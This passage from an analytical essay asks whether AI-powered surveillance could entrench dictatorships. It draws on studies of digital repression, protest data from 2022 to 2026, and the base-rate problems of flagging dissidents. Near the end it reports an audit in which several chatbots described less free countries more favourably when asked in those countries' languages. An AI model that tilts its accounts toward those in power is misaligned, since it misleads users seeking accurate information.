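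Consider a citizen who is exactly undecided. She doesn't know whether other people's impressions are more or less hopeful than hers, so every turnout from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. The chance that turnout exceeds θ is then 1 − θ. Since she is undecided, this chance must equal *c*, so the dividing line lies where θ equals 1 − *c*. The uprising succeeds if:

θ < 1 − *c*

Suppose half the citizens would be enough to overthrow the ruler, so θ is 0.5. The uprising succeeds if the cost *c* is 0.2, because 0.5 is less than 0.8, but fails if *c* is 0.6, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Everyone wants the ruler gone in both cases, but when the cost is high they stay at home because each expects too many others to do the same.

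Surveillance can help the ruler by raising either number. It raises *c* if people expect the police to identify and punish them, and it raises θ if the police know where to stand and which organisers to arrest. But the inequality doesn't include the ruler's own knowledge, so discovering that 30% of citizens could overthrow him makes him no safer until he acts on it.

A ruler's actions may reveal his weakness. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a similar game in which a policymaker can first intervene to make an attack less appealing. When citizens' private information is fairly imprecise, intervening helps a policymaker in a strong position and hurts one in a weak position. A sudden wave of arrests could suggest to people who thought their ruler was invincible that he is worried. He could make the arrests secretly, but then they would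 deter fewer people.

A ruler can also try to control what people believe about his strength and about each other. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) examines how a regime's defender could choose what information people receive to keep them from coordinating. It assumes that he can commit to any information policy, which most real rulers cannot do. Still, a ruler who could read everyone's messages would at least find out whether they believed his propaganda.

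Better information for the ruler doesn't by itself change how many people dislike him. It also can't prevent a bad harvest, or guarantee that the police will shoot when he orders them to.

### When only the ruler knows

In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran says that if people's preferences had been written on their foreheads, everyone could have seen that Russians were about to topple the Romanovs. AI surveillance might let the police learn people's preferences while citizens still couldn't see each other's.

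Suppose 80 out of 100 citizens oppose the ruler, and each of the 80 would protest if she could count on at least 30 others. Each thinks there are only about ten opponents, so they all stay at home. If only the ruler learns the real number, he can watch the angriest people, replace unreliable officials and keep telling everyone that the country loves him. The 80 still think there are only about ten of them, and revolt becomes harder. If everyone learns the real number together, in public, each of the 80 can expect enough others to join her, and the ruler can no longer pretend that the country loves him.

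It matters that the 80 opponents learn the true figure together, because someone who gets it in a private letter may wonder whether anyone else got one and stay at home. An opposition could therefore damage the ruler more by publishing his own figures than by merely criticising him, but only if enough people oppose him. If only 20 out of 100 do, publishing the figure shows them that they are too few.

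Rulers have long had an advantage in learning what the public thinks. Kuran points out that a citizen could poll her neighbours, but polling takes time and money, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Political leaders can employ specialists who gather information more cheaply. People outside government could use language models to estimate opinion from public posts, but they can't read millions of private messages as a government might, so AI probably widens the gap.

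A better-informed ruler might also avoid some mistakes. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support shortly before it became the backbone of the revolution. Kuran attributes the French and Iranian revolutions largely to rulers relaxing repression, which let people see how many others were unhappy. A ruler who knew what people really thought could judge when relaxing repression was dangerous. But he might still be unable to give them what they wanted. Kuran doubts, for example, that the Shah would have embraced Khomeini's version of Islam even to keep his throne.

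Surveillance inside the home could also make pretending to support the government harder to bear. Kuran says in an interview with Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences. Someone who used to complain to her husband in the evening would have to pretend then too. In Kuran's model, the more painful pretending becomes, the readier people are to oppose the government openly. But fear of punishment discourages open opposition, and in a police state that fear would often outweigh the discomfort of pretending.

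### Does social progress depend on breaking rules unnoticed?

Most political change falls short of revolution, but some of it may also need secrecy. Schneier and Penney argue that people who feel watched censor themselves and conform, even if nobody punishes them. They worry most about what this would do to a society over decades.

Schneier and Penney's examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Many people once considered both immoral, and both were illegal. Public opinion gradually became more tolerant, and the law changed later. They say this required a counterculture that could experiment and show everyone else that morality could change. If AI surveillance prevents such experiments, they write, social progress becomes "impossible".

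An earlier essay, *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), makes the same argument by imagining police who catch every offender. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the state had enforced its laws perfectly since the 1850s, its voters might never have known a same-sex couple. The essay also asks how people could have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it.

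In his 2018 essay, Schneier applies this to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. With modern surveillance, the police could have found the secret bars and the people passing round recipes for spirits. Fewer people would have discussed the harm Prohibition was doing, and the ban might still be in force. He adds that surveillance could also lead to new bans, because people who see their neighbours doing things they disapprove of may demand that those things be outlawed.

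The best objection is that many reformers broke the law as publicly as they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the examples of Gandhi's Salt March, suffragists who voted illegally and protesters who sat at whites-only lunch counters. A suffragist who voted unnoticed would have achieved very little. The philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, makes openness part of the definition because he thinks civil disobedience is a way of addressing the majority, and he compares it to public speech. Schneier partly agrees. He writes that the public nature of gay relationships finally overcame bigotry, but that privacy was essential at the beginning, while people were experimenting and building a community.

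His argument is more convincing for some causes than for others. People had to live in same-sex relationships before their neighbours could see that these were harmless. Campaigners for women's suffrage didn't need women to vote in secret first, because they could point to New Zealand, where women had been voting since 1893. A closely watched country can learn from freer ones in this way, at least while some remain, so "impossible" is too strong.

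A reader who commented on Schneier's essay makes a different objection, that American states legalised marijuana during the years of expanded surveillance after the September 2001 attacks. But the same reader suggests that the authorities had more important things to worry about than people smoking marijuana. Surveillance that nobody uses to enforce a law is weak evidence of what would happen if a machine enforced every law automatically.

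Open protest isn't safe from surveillance either. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, protesters who announce their plans give the authorities a chance to stop them. Open protest also depends on the public being able to hear about it. Gandhi wrote to the British viceroy before he marched to the sea to make salt, and newspapers around the world covered the march. A government that controlled both the police and the press could have arrested him immediately, and few people would have known why.

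## Whether surveillance has kept regimes in power

Governments have spied on their opponents for centuries, so researchers can check whether the ones that spy more last longer. They have compared dictatorships around the world, cities within China, and municipalities within Poland. Surveillance seems to make protest somewhat rarer, but the evidence that it keeps regimes in power is much weaker.

### Digital repression around the world

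Protest threatens dictators more than it used to, so a tool that prevents protests is more useful to them now than it was in 1970. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts 198 authoritarian regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16% to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, coups caused only about 9% of the falls and protests caused 23%.

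To find out whether digital tools do this, the researchers used experts' yearly ratings of how much each government monitored, censored and shut down social media, how much it filtered and shut down the internet, and whether it ran its own alternatives to social media. The researchers combined the six ratings into one score, then checked what happened in the year after a government's score rose.

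A one-unit rise in government control, slightly more than the typical spread between regimes, cut the chance of any anti-government protest that year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The usual chance was 58%, so a government that tightened its control could still expect protests in most years.

The evidence on regime survival is weaker. Across regimes, a score one unit higher was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7%. This result was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. Within the same regime over time, the estimated effect was close to zero.

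If the more favourable estimate is right, the yearly risk would fall from 3.7% to 2.4%, and a regime would last about 42 years on average instead of 27. Its chance of lasting a century would rise from about 2% to 9%. That is a substantial gain for a regime, but it cuts the yearly risk by only about a third, and lock-in for a thousand years would need roughly a 300-fold cut.

A high score didn't guarantee that a regime would survive. Ben Ali's Tunisia had a higher average score than China, and his regime fell in 2011.

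The score is also a rough measure of surveillance, because only one of its six parts measures monitoring. A government may shut down the internet because it has failed to find the organisers. The data end in 2017, when few governments had much AI for surveillance.

The same three researchers made a bolder claim in Foreign Affairs. According to a summary by CNAS (2020), the Washington think tank where Kendall-Taylor works, they argued that the new tools in many ways rival or improve on the Stasi's methods. This is plausible for how much a ruler can find out and how little it costs him, but the researchers' own figures leave it unclear whether the knowledge keeps him in office.

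### Facial recognition and the weather in China

Police buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so a researcher who simply compared cities might find more protests where there was more equipment, even if the equipment worked.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around part of this problem. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. They found that police bought more facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, purchases there rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

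They then estimated how much the weather affects unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city can keep a crowd from gathering there. The police don't control the weather, so the researchers could treat it as an almost random influence on unrest. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, the same protest-friendly weather should lead to less unrest in cities that already have a lot of the technology.

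In prefectures that had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, it was smaller by half or more. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were deterred less by being filmed than by the chance of being identified.

Beraja and colleagues also found that AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably isn't just a sign that modern, well-run cities are calmer. A year after buying facial recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the premise that AI replaces some surveillance labour.

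This is the best evidence so far that AI can suppress unrest, but it has weaknesses. Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so a city that bought a lot of AI may also have become stricter in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard in two of their four versions. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats, and local trouble of this kind rarely endangers the Communist Party. The researchers themselves don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

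They also found that police contracts awarded after unrest help to fund better technology. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 49% more software products, including some for shops and other private customers. It was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. A protest in a Chinese city can therefore lead to better software for police in other countries.

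### Arresting a few people instead of paying everyone

Dictators also stay in power by giving people things they want, such as schools, clinics and farm subsidies. This is expensive if the ruler doesn't know who his opponents are. Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, 20 of whom would organise a protest. If the police can't tell which 20, the government has to keep all 1,000 reasonably content, but if they can, arresting the 20 is cheaper.

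In *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2020), Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

Some counties got the system before others. Xu compared changes in spending in the early counties with changes in the rest over the same years, assuming that spending would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. Spending on public security grew between 3.6% and 11.6% more in counties with the system, depending on the method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly.

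A later phase added networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. The number of recorded political prisoners nearly doubled in the pilot areas compared with others, but the numbers were small. The average was 0.13 prisoners per county each year, and the increase was about 0.1, which would be about 66 more recorded prisoners a year across all 660 areas. The real figure is probably higher, because outsiders never hear about many arrests.

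By 2017 the difference between the two groups had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. Xu's data can't show which explanation is right. This matters a great deal because the first would mean the system had worked so well that it ran out of targets, while the second would mean it had stopped working.

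The early counties may also have been unusual. Xu identified them from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave to about 40 prefectures for excellent work on the project, and police who win awards may have been keener to begin with. Xu used several methods to allow for such differences and found with each one that security spending rose.

None of this shows whether the government became safer. A ruler who cuts clinics because he can now arrest protest organisers may face fewer protests this year but have more people who hate him in ten years. Better information doesn't seem to make rulers gentler either. Frantz and colleagues found that when dictatorships increased digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase as well.

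### Surveillance that annoys people

Spying on people can also make them angry enough to protest. In an influential 2022 study, Hager and Krakowski examined records from 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south of communist Poland. Municipalities with more secret police officers had more strikes in the name of Solidarity, the independent trade union whose movement eventually brought down the government. The study covered 276 of these strikes between 1980 and 1986.

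Former dissidents said that some people protested because they were furious at being spied on. Others wanted to prove that they weren't informers, and open protest was a convincing way to do it. One man suspected of informing went on a public hunger strike.

A simpler explanation is that the secret police sent officers to troublesome places. To rule this out, Hager and Krakowski used the placement of Catholic priests. In the early years of the regime, the secret police had recruited some priests as informers, often through blackmail, and these priests helped recruit others. Since the Church decided where priests served, it was largely a matter of chance whether a village had a priest the police could recruit. If villages with such priests later had both more officers and more strikes, surveillance was probably causing the strikes.

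The evidence from the priests is weaker than it first seemed. Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected a calculation error in *Does State Repression Spark Protests*, which reduced the estimated effect of each extra officer on strikes from 0.15 standard deviations to 0.04. The margin of error is now about −0.06 to 0.14, so surveillance could have reduced strikes slightly or increased them quite a lot. Hager and Krakowski note that they have other evidence for the link and that the corrected test uses few observations.

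Their other main finding survived the correction. In places with more officers, people did less to sabotage the "voluntary" Saturday work that the state in practice required. Surveillance may therefore have got Poles to work on Saturdays without stopping them from going on strike.

A camera may cause less anger than an informer, because nobody has to wonder which colleague has betrayed them. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that digital surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and each other. But they argue that the effect fades as people get used to being watched and reconsider how risky it is to break a rule. If so, a government would have to keep punishing people to keep them careful.

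*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (2025), a companion paper, suggests that people weigh the benefits of surveillance against its risks, and that their reaction depends on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether they know that the state wants to control them. It draws on two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents. Survey answers on this subject are doubtful, because people who think the government is watching them have good reason to give researchers a safe answer.

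### East Germany in 1989

The Stasi knew its opponents well. In June 1989 it counted about 2,500 people in some 160 opposition groups. At the end of August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his senior officers whether there might be another uprising like the one in June 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed. One of them assured him that there wouldn't be, because it was their job to prevent it.

On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. That was 28 times as many as the Stasi had counted in opposition groups nationwide, and most of the marchers had probably never done anything that would have included them in that count. Police and soldiers were waiting with weapons, but the authorities decided not to use them. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

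Much of what brought the regime down was outside the Stasi's control. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which let East Germans leave in large numbers. Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government. More complete files would not have changed either fact. Jedlitschka blames leaders who ignored the reports they already had.

The Stasi may still have prevented several uprisings. There was none on the scale of 1953 for the next 36 years, while the Stasi grew enormously. But the Wall, the memory of the tanks and a fairly steady supply of jobs and housing may also explain the quiet, and there is no good way to separate these causes using a single country.

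### Protests from 2022 to 2026

Recent protests took place in countries with very different powers of surveillance.

| Country and date | What set off the protests | How the government responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, November 2022 | A deadly fire during covid restrictions | Censored posts and later detained participants | It eased the restrictions and stayed in power |
| Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Cut the internet and shot protesters | The prime minister fled |
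| Nepal, September 2025 | A ban on social media, and corruption | Shot protesters, then lifted the ban | The prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, September–October 2025 | Power and water cuts | Imposed a curfew and used force | Soldiers joined the protesters and took power |
| Iran, December 2025–January 2026 | A collapsing currency | Cut the internet and killed thousands | It was still in power at the end of January |

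China had by far the most surveillance of the five, but it didn't stop crowds from forming. After a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, many Chinese blamed covid barriers for slowing the rescue. Within days people were gathering in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding blank sheets of paper. There was little planning for the police to discover. Videos spread faster than censors could delete them, and people who saw them went out.

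The surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. They phoned or visited people who had been near the protests in Beijing, some of whom suspected that the police had identified them from phone mast records. Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had joined a vigil there, recorded a video for her friends to release if she disappeared. The police detained her that December and released her on bail about four months later.

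The government dropped most of its covid rules on 7 December. The protests may have sped this up, but it is hard to say by how much, because officials had begun to relax the rules two weeks before the fire, the economy was suffering, and the virus was already spreading too fast to contain.

Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh lost power in 2024 even though the state could intercept calls and messages through a national monitoring centre. The government also shut down the internet that July, but the crowds kept growing. On 5 August, when the army would no longer fire on people to enforce the curfew, Hasina fled to India. UN investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died in the protests.

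In 2023 the security company Sekoia reported that Madagascar's government had probably used Predator, a rival to the spyware Pegasus, against people inside the country. If so, it didn't keep President Andry Rajoelina in power in 2025, when the elite army unit that had helped bring him to power in 2009 joined the protesters.

Nepal was a democracy, so its case is weaker evidence about dictatorships, but it shows that a crowd may need little secrecy to organise. After the prime minister resigned, thousands of young Nepalis used Discord, an online chat service that anyone could join, to discuss who should replace him. They favoured Sushila Karki, the former chief justice, who became interim prime minister a few days later.

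Some earlier movements won despite digital repression. *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, lists Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia, but concludes that governments usually have the advantage online. Neither these countries nor the three whose governments fell in 2024 and 2025 had a surveillance system comparable to China's. They are good evidence that ordinary digital repression can fail, but weak evidence about whether much stronger repression can.

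Iran gives less reason for optimism. Its government already had Russian facial recognition and Chinese internet controls when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike at the end of December 2025 as the currency collapsed. Protests spread across the country. The authorities cut off nearly all internet access on 8 January, and over the next two days security forces shot huge numbers of people. The government put the death toll at 3,117. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed more than 6,000 deaths by the end of the month, and some estimates were far higher.

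Surveillance did not prevent the Iranian protests, and they ended mainly because of gunfire. Surveillance probably helped the authorities find protesters afterwards. Iranians reported receiving text messages warning them that the authorities knew they had been at a gathering.

The shutdown also limited the government's own surveillance. Protesters who are offline can't share videos or arrange where to meet, but they also aren't sending messages for the police to read. The phone network may still record where people are, and officers can collect camera footage later. But a ruler who relies mostly on reading messages loses much of his information when he is in the most danger.

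### Why fewer nonviolent campaigns succeed

Protest movements now fail more often, as one would expect if surveillance were helping governments. According to the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, compared with about 34% in the 2010s.

Chenoweth suggests several reasons, and surveillance is only part of one of them. Governments have learned from each other how to deal with protests. But the movements have changed as well:

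- They are smaller. The average campaign had 2.7% of the population taking part at its peak in the 1990s, and 1.3% in the 2010s.
- They rely more on marches and less on strikes, which cost a government more.
- They can bring out a crowd quickly through social media, without first building an organisation that could plan the next step or negotiate.
- More of them have a violent fringe, which puts off potential supporters and gives the police an excuse.

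Surveillance could be behind some of these changes. For example, people may stay at home because they are afraid of cameras, which would make movements smaller. But armed rebellions have also been failing more often, with fewer than one in ten succeeding in the 2010s, and facial recognition is probably not the main reason for that. Many of the dictatorships that were easier to overthrow had also fallen by 2010, so later campaigns faced tougher opponents on average.

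The success rate of nonviolent campaigns can fall while just as many governments fall, if there are more campaigns. For example, a 65% success rate across 40 campaigns gives 26 successes, and a 34% rate across 80 gives about 27. There were more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade on record, and some of the extra ones probably had so little chance of success that nobody would have attempted them before social media.

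### Why the effect is hard to measure

Regimes that survive longer have more time to buy surveillance equipment. If cameras had no effect and every dictatorship installed 1,000 a year until it fell, one that fell after five years would have 5,000 cameras and one that lasted twenty years would have 20,000. A researcher comparing the two might wrongly conclude that cameras keep dictators in power. Frantz and colleagues allow for each regime's age and wealth, which helps, but nobody has a good measure of factors such as the loyalty of its army.

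The opposite problem arises when surveillance works. If the police quietly stop nine out of ten planned protests, the records contain only the tenth. That country could look the same as one where people planned only one protest and the police did nothing. The Chinese weather study partly avoids this problem because it starts from weather that makes unrest more likely whether or not the police are watching, but it covers only small local events.

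There have also been too few collapses to detect a moderate effect. Frantz and colleagues had 41, in roughly 1,080 combined years of rule across all the regimes. If half of those years had heavy digital repression, and it cut the risk of collapse by a third, we would expect about 14 collapses in that half and 20 in the other. A gap of six or seven can easily arise by chance, so a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Their failure to find a reliable effect is therefore weak evidence that digital repression has no effect.

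Digital repression did not lock dictators in between 2001 and 2017, whatever smaller effect it had. A 300-fold cut in the risk of collapse would have been obvious, because the heavily repressive half of regimes would probably have had no collapses at all. Tunisia's regime was near the top of the digital repression scale and still fell.

Newer tools could have much stronger effects than the ones studied. The data in the Chinese and worldwide studies of digital repression end by 2020, and AI systems that can find and exploit large numbers of security flaws appeared only in 2026. No government is yet known to have combined mass surveillance with automated hacking at full strength.

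Xinjiang is probably the closest case. The police there had cameras, the data system described earlier and, in some places, the compulsory JingWang app, so they had little need to hack anyone. Open protest by Uyghurs became very rare after 2017. But the authorities were also sending hundreds of thousands of people to camps, which alone could explain why protest became so rare.

Even so, crowds marched through Ürümqi on the night after the fire in November 2022. Judging by the videos, most of the marchers were Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority. They were under many of the same cameras as their Uyghur neighbours but could expect much milder punishment.

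## False alarms and frightened officials

In 2022, cameras all over Ürümqi could film people marching, but the police couldn't use them to tell beforehand who would march. A ruler who watches everyone still has to guess which few people among millions are dangerous, and much of what he knows comes from people who are afraid of him.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't remove this problem. Software that predicts threats needs a threshold, as facial recognition does. Lowering the threshold means the police miss fewer opponents but punish more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that a ruler can choose which mistake to make more often, but can't avoid both, even with better software.

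They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. Searching a whole population for people who have done nothing yet is much harder. The lock-in argument depends on AI doing this too, because one of its premises is that the police can stop an opposition before it organises.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a country has a billion adults, and 100,000 of them are organising against the government. A system flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 99,000 organisers, but it also flags about 10 million harmless people, so only about 1% of the people on its list are organisers.

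| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | Harmless people on the list | Organisers on the list | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 99,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

This happens because organisers are so rare. There are 9,999 other people for each organiser, so even a tiny error rate among the others produces many false alarms. Wrongly flagging only one in every 10,000 harmless people would be remarkably accurate. Programs that infer people's traits from their posts make far more mistakes than that, and a plan to organise is probably harder to detect than a job or a home city.

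A government can reduce false alarms without better software by raising the risk score at which it flags someone. If the scores of organisers and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, cutting the share of other people wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the share of organisers caught from 99% to about 82%. A weaker system that catches 80% of organisers at the 1% rate would catch only about 29% at the 0.01% rate.

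Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That is true, but a ruler may not need perfection. Catching 82% of organisers would cripple many movements, though in Granovetter's riot example, one person the police miss can be enough to start the riot.

The ruler also gets far fewer false alarms when he starts with a smaller group. Suppose the police already know one organiser, and 25 of her 500 contacts are also organisers. The system that wrongly flagged 10 million people nationwide would flag nearly all 25, plus about five other contacts. If ten of an army's 2,000 senior officers were plotting a coup, it would flag about ten plotters and 20 loyal officers, and a dictator could simply retire all 30. Plotters are careful, so no system is likely to catch 99% of them. But being rare protects ordinary citizens who resist in a huge population much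 better than it protects conspirators close to the ruler.

### Checking the list again

Doctors have the same problem when they screen people for a rare disease, so they give a more careful test to everyone who tests positive on a cheap one. A government could have a second AI system examine everyone the first one flagged. If the second system is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, about 98,000 organisers and 100,000 harmless people remain. A third such check would leave about 97,000 organisers and 1,000 harmless people.

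At the prices used earlier for reading a city's messages, rereading a year of messages would cost only about $10 a person, or $100 million for everyone on the first list. On these assumptions, two more checks change the arithmetic of rare events a great deal, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change it.

The assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes is doubtful. A law student who reads banned books, has a cousin abroad and switches her phone off at night will look suspicious to any system that uses those records. If the second check clears only half of the harmless people flagged by the first, 5 million remain and organisers still make up about 2% of the list.

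People could do the checking instead. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that this creates a bottleneck, and its severity depends on how often the list changes. At an hour per person, about 5,000 officers could get through the first list in a year, a small number for such a large country. If the system produced a new list of the same size every week, the government would need about 260,000 officers. If officers spent only 20 seconds on each person, as Israeli analysts reportedly did on each target suggested by Lavender, fewer than 30 could finish one list in a year, but their checks would be cursory.

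A bigger problem is that the police seldom find out who would have organised a protest, whereas doctors eventually find out who was ill. If the police jail a harmless woman and she never protests, their records look the same as if they had prevented a revolt. If they torture her, she may confess to planning one. Software trained on such records will go on flagging people like her.

### When a ruler can afford mistakes

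False alarms matter less to the ruler if his punishments take up no prison space and officials can quickly undo them. For example, he could fine flagged people, stop them from buying train tickets or block their promotions.

Mild measures may also cause less anger. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises research by Zirui Yang, who argues that Chinese citizens come to see censorship as normal when it also covers minor matters. A government that occasionally inconveniences everyone could therefore face less opposition than one that harshly punishes a few.

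But mild measures may not stop people who have a serious grievance. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province couldn't get their money out. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly turned the customers' covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling to protest. The officials didn't have to arrest anyone, but the trick became public, and customers still protested that July. The protest ended in violence. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as a failure of control by threshold, but it is a better example of deliberate abuse than of a false alarm, because the officials knew whom they were stopping.

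A leaked bulletin from Xinjiang, which the Tunisian news site Inkyfada (2019) published in English, covers one week in June 2017. The region's data system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four southern prefectures, home to about ten million people. The authorities criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to "education and training", locking up about two-thirds of the list within days. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials considered almost everyone the system flagged to be suitable for detention or internment.

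The Chinese government says that people in the centres could go home regularly and that there were no orders for detention camps. ICIJ, the network of investigative journalists that published the leak, had linguists and other experts verify the documents. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the 24,412 people had planned any opposition, but false alarms evidently didn't deter the authorities.

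An inaccurate system can still frighten people into obedience. In the example of a billion adults, 99 out of 100 people flagged are harmless. But the system flags 99% of organisers and only 1% of everyone else, so staying quiet is much safer than organising. If the police instead arrested people at random to fill a quota, obeying would not make anyone safer.

Stalin's police came closer to that. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) describes how Moscow set regional targets for executions and imprisonments. In July 1937 the police chief of Western Siberia offered to execute or send to camps about 26,000 people, and Moscow gave him a target of 17,000. Official records for 1930–32 and 1937–38 count 715,272 executions and 928,892 sentences to camps for "counter-revolutionary" offences. Together these made up 1.5% of the adult population, more than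 the 1% whom the imaginary system wrongly flags, and Stalin stayed in power until he died.

*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), by the same three economists, argues that a dictator with poor information may knowingly punish innocent people to make sure he removes his real enemies. If only one in ten of the people he arrests is an enemy, he has to arrest 10,000 to remove 1,000. Better AI could reduce the number of victims, but it could also encourage him to hunt for opponents he would previously have ignored. The Soviet archives fit this theory, though one dictator's records can't rule out paranoia as an explanation.

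Anastasopoulos and Lian think part of AI's power is a "panopticon bluff", named after a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They expect fear to fade once people see the system fail. That seems right when a camera can't recognise someone in a mask, but a mistake that sends a harmless neighbour to a camp is more likely to increase fear.

### What frightened people don't write

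Software that looks for dissent has to be trained on examples of it, and frightened people provide few. Eddie Yang, a political scientist who has tested how well AI can censor, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes research in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored their political sensitivity using a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that AI trained on what people dared to post was worse at recognising what they might say in a crisis. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think, so a ruler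 would get the worst results when he most needed good ones.

Yang did find that adding posts Chinese speakers had written on Twitter helped a lot. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says this has limits because people on Weibo use coded language that may not appear on foreign sites. A reader of Farrell's article compares the idea to an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. Caplan thinks free neighbours weaken a totalitarian regime, but they may also help its censors, and a world government would lose that help.

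This problem is probably smaller with current language models, which are trained on a lot of foreign text and can often infer what a coded phrase means from its context. Censorship can still limit them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan tells Truex in an interview that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about a visit to the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. The police could presumably use a version without that restriction.

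Software can also be useful for surveillance even if it censors poorly. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) find that automated censorship in China often differs from human censors' decisions, but that its main strength is profiling users and sorting information.

Hacking people's phones would give a ruler more honest information only until they assumed that the police read everything.

### Officials who hide bad news

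Rulers also get false information from their own officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials have reason to hide trouble when leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Western Siberia's police chief exaggerated the threat when he offered Moscow so many victims. A ruler may trust a risk score more than a mayor's letter, even if the mayor supplied the data behind the score.

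Machines might help because they lack officials' fear of losing their jobs. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says in Truex's interview that AI could let a government rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own. Her argument is most convincing for things machines can measure directly. A camera can help count a crowd whether or not the mayor reports it, and satellite pictures can show that a harvest has failed.

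But officials still choose where to put the cameras and what counts as an incident. A police chief who wants fewer incidents on record can raise the threshold for an alert, just as he could once have thrown away a report. Someone also has to be brave enough to build a system that will show the president that people hate him.

Language models can also pick up flattery from the text they process. Fortune (2026) reports an audit that put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to several American models. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions when the researchers asked in the country's main language instead of English. Waight and Yang, who have written about the research, say the findings held when they repeated it. The audit tested public chatbots. A ruler could also give his own system secret reports, but these would help only if the officials who wrote them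 had told the truth.

### Mistakes that nobody may correct

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that such errors accumulate when nobody is allowed to correct the people in charge. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* explains his distinction between systems that correct themselves, such as science and to a large extent democracy, and those that don't. In a totalitarian state, all information flows to the centre, which can't process it all and makes serious mistakes.

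AI could help the centre process more information. Farrell quotes a 2018 essay in which Harari himself suggested that concentrating information in one place could become a "decisive advantage" for authoritarian regimes. But processing more information doesn't make anyone freer to tell the ruler he is wrong.

Suppose a government makes ten serious mistakes a year. If it fixes half of its outstanding mistakes each year, the backlog will level off at about 20. If it fixes only 5%, the backlog will climb towards 200.

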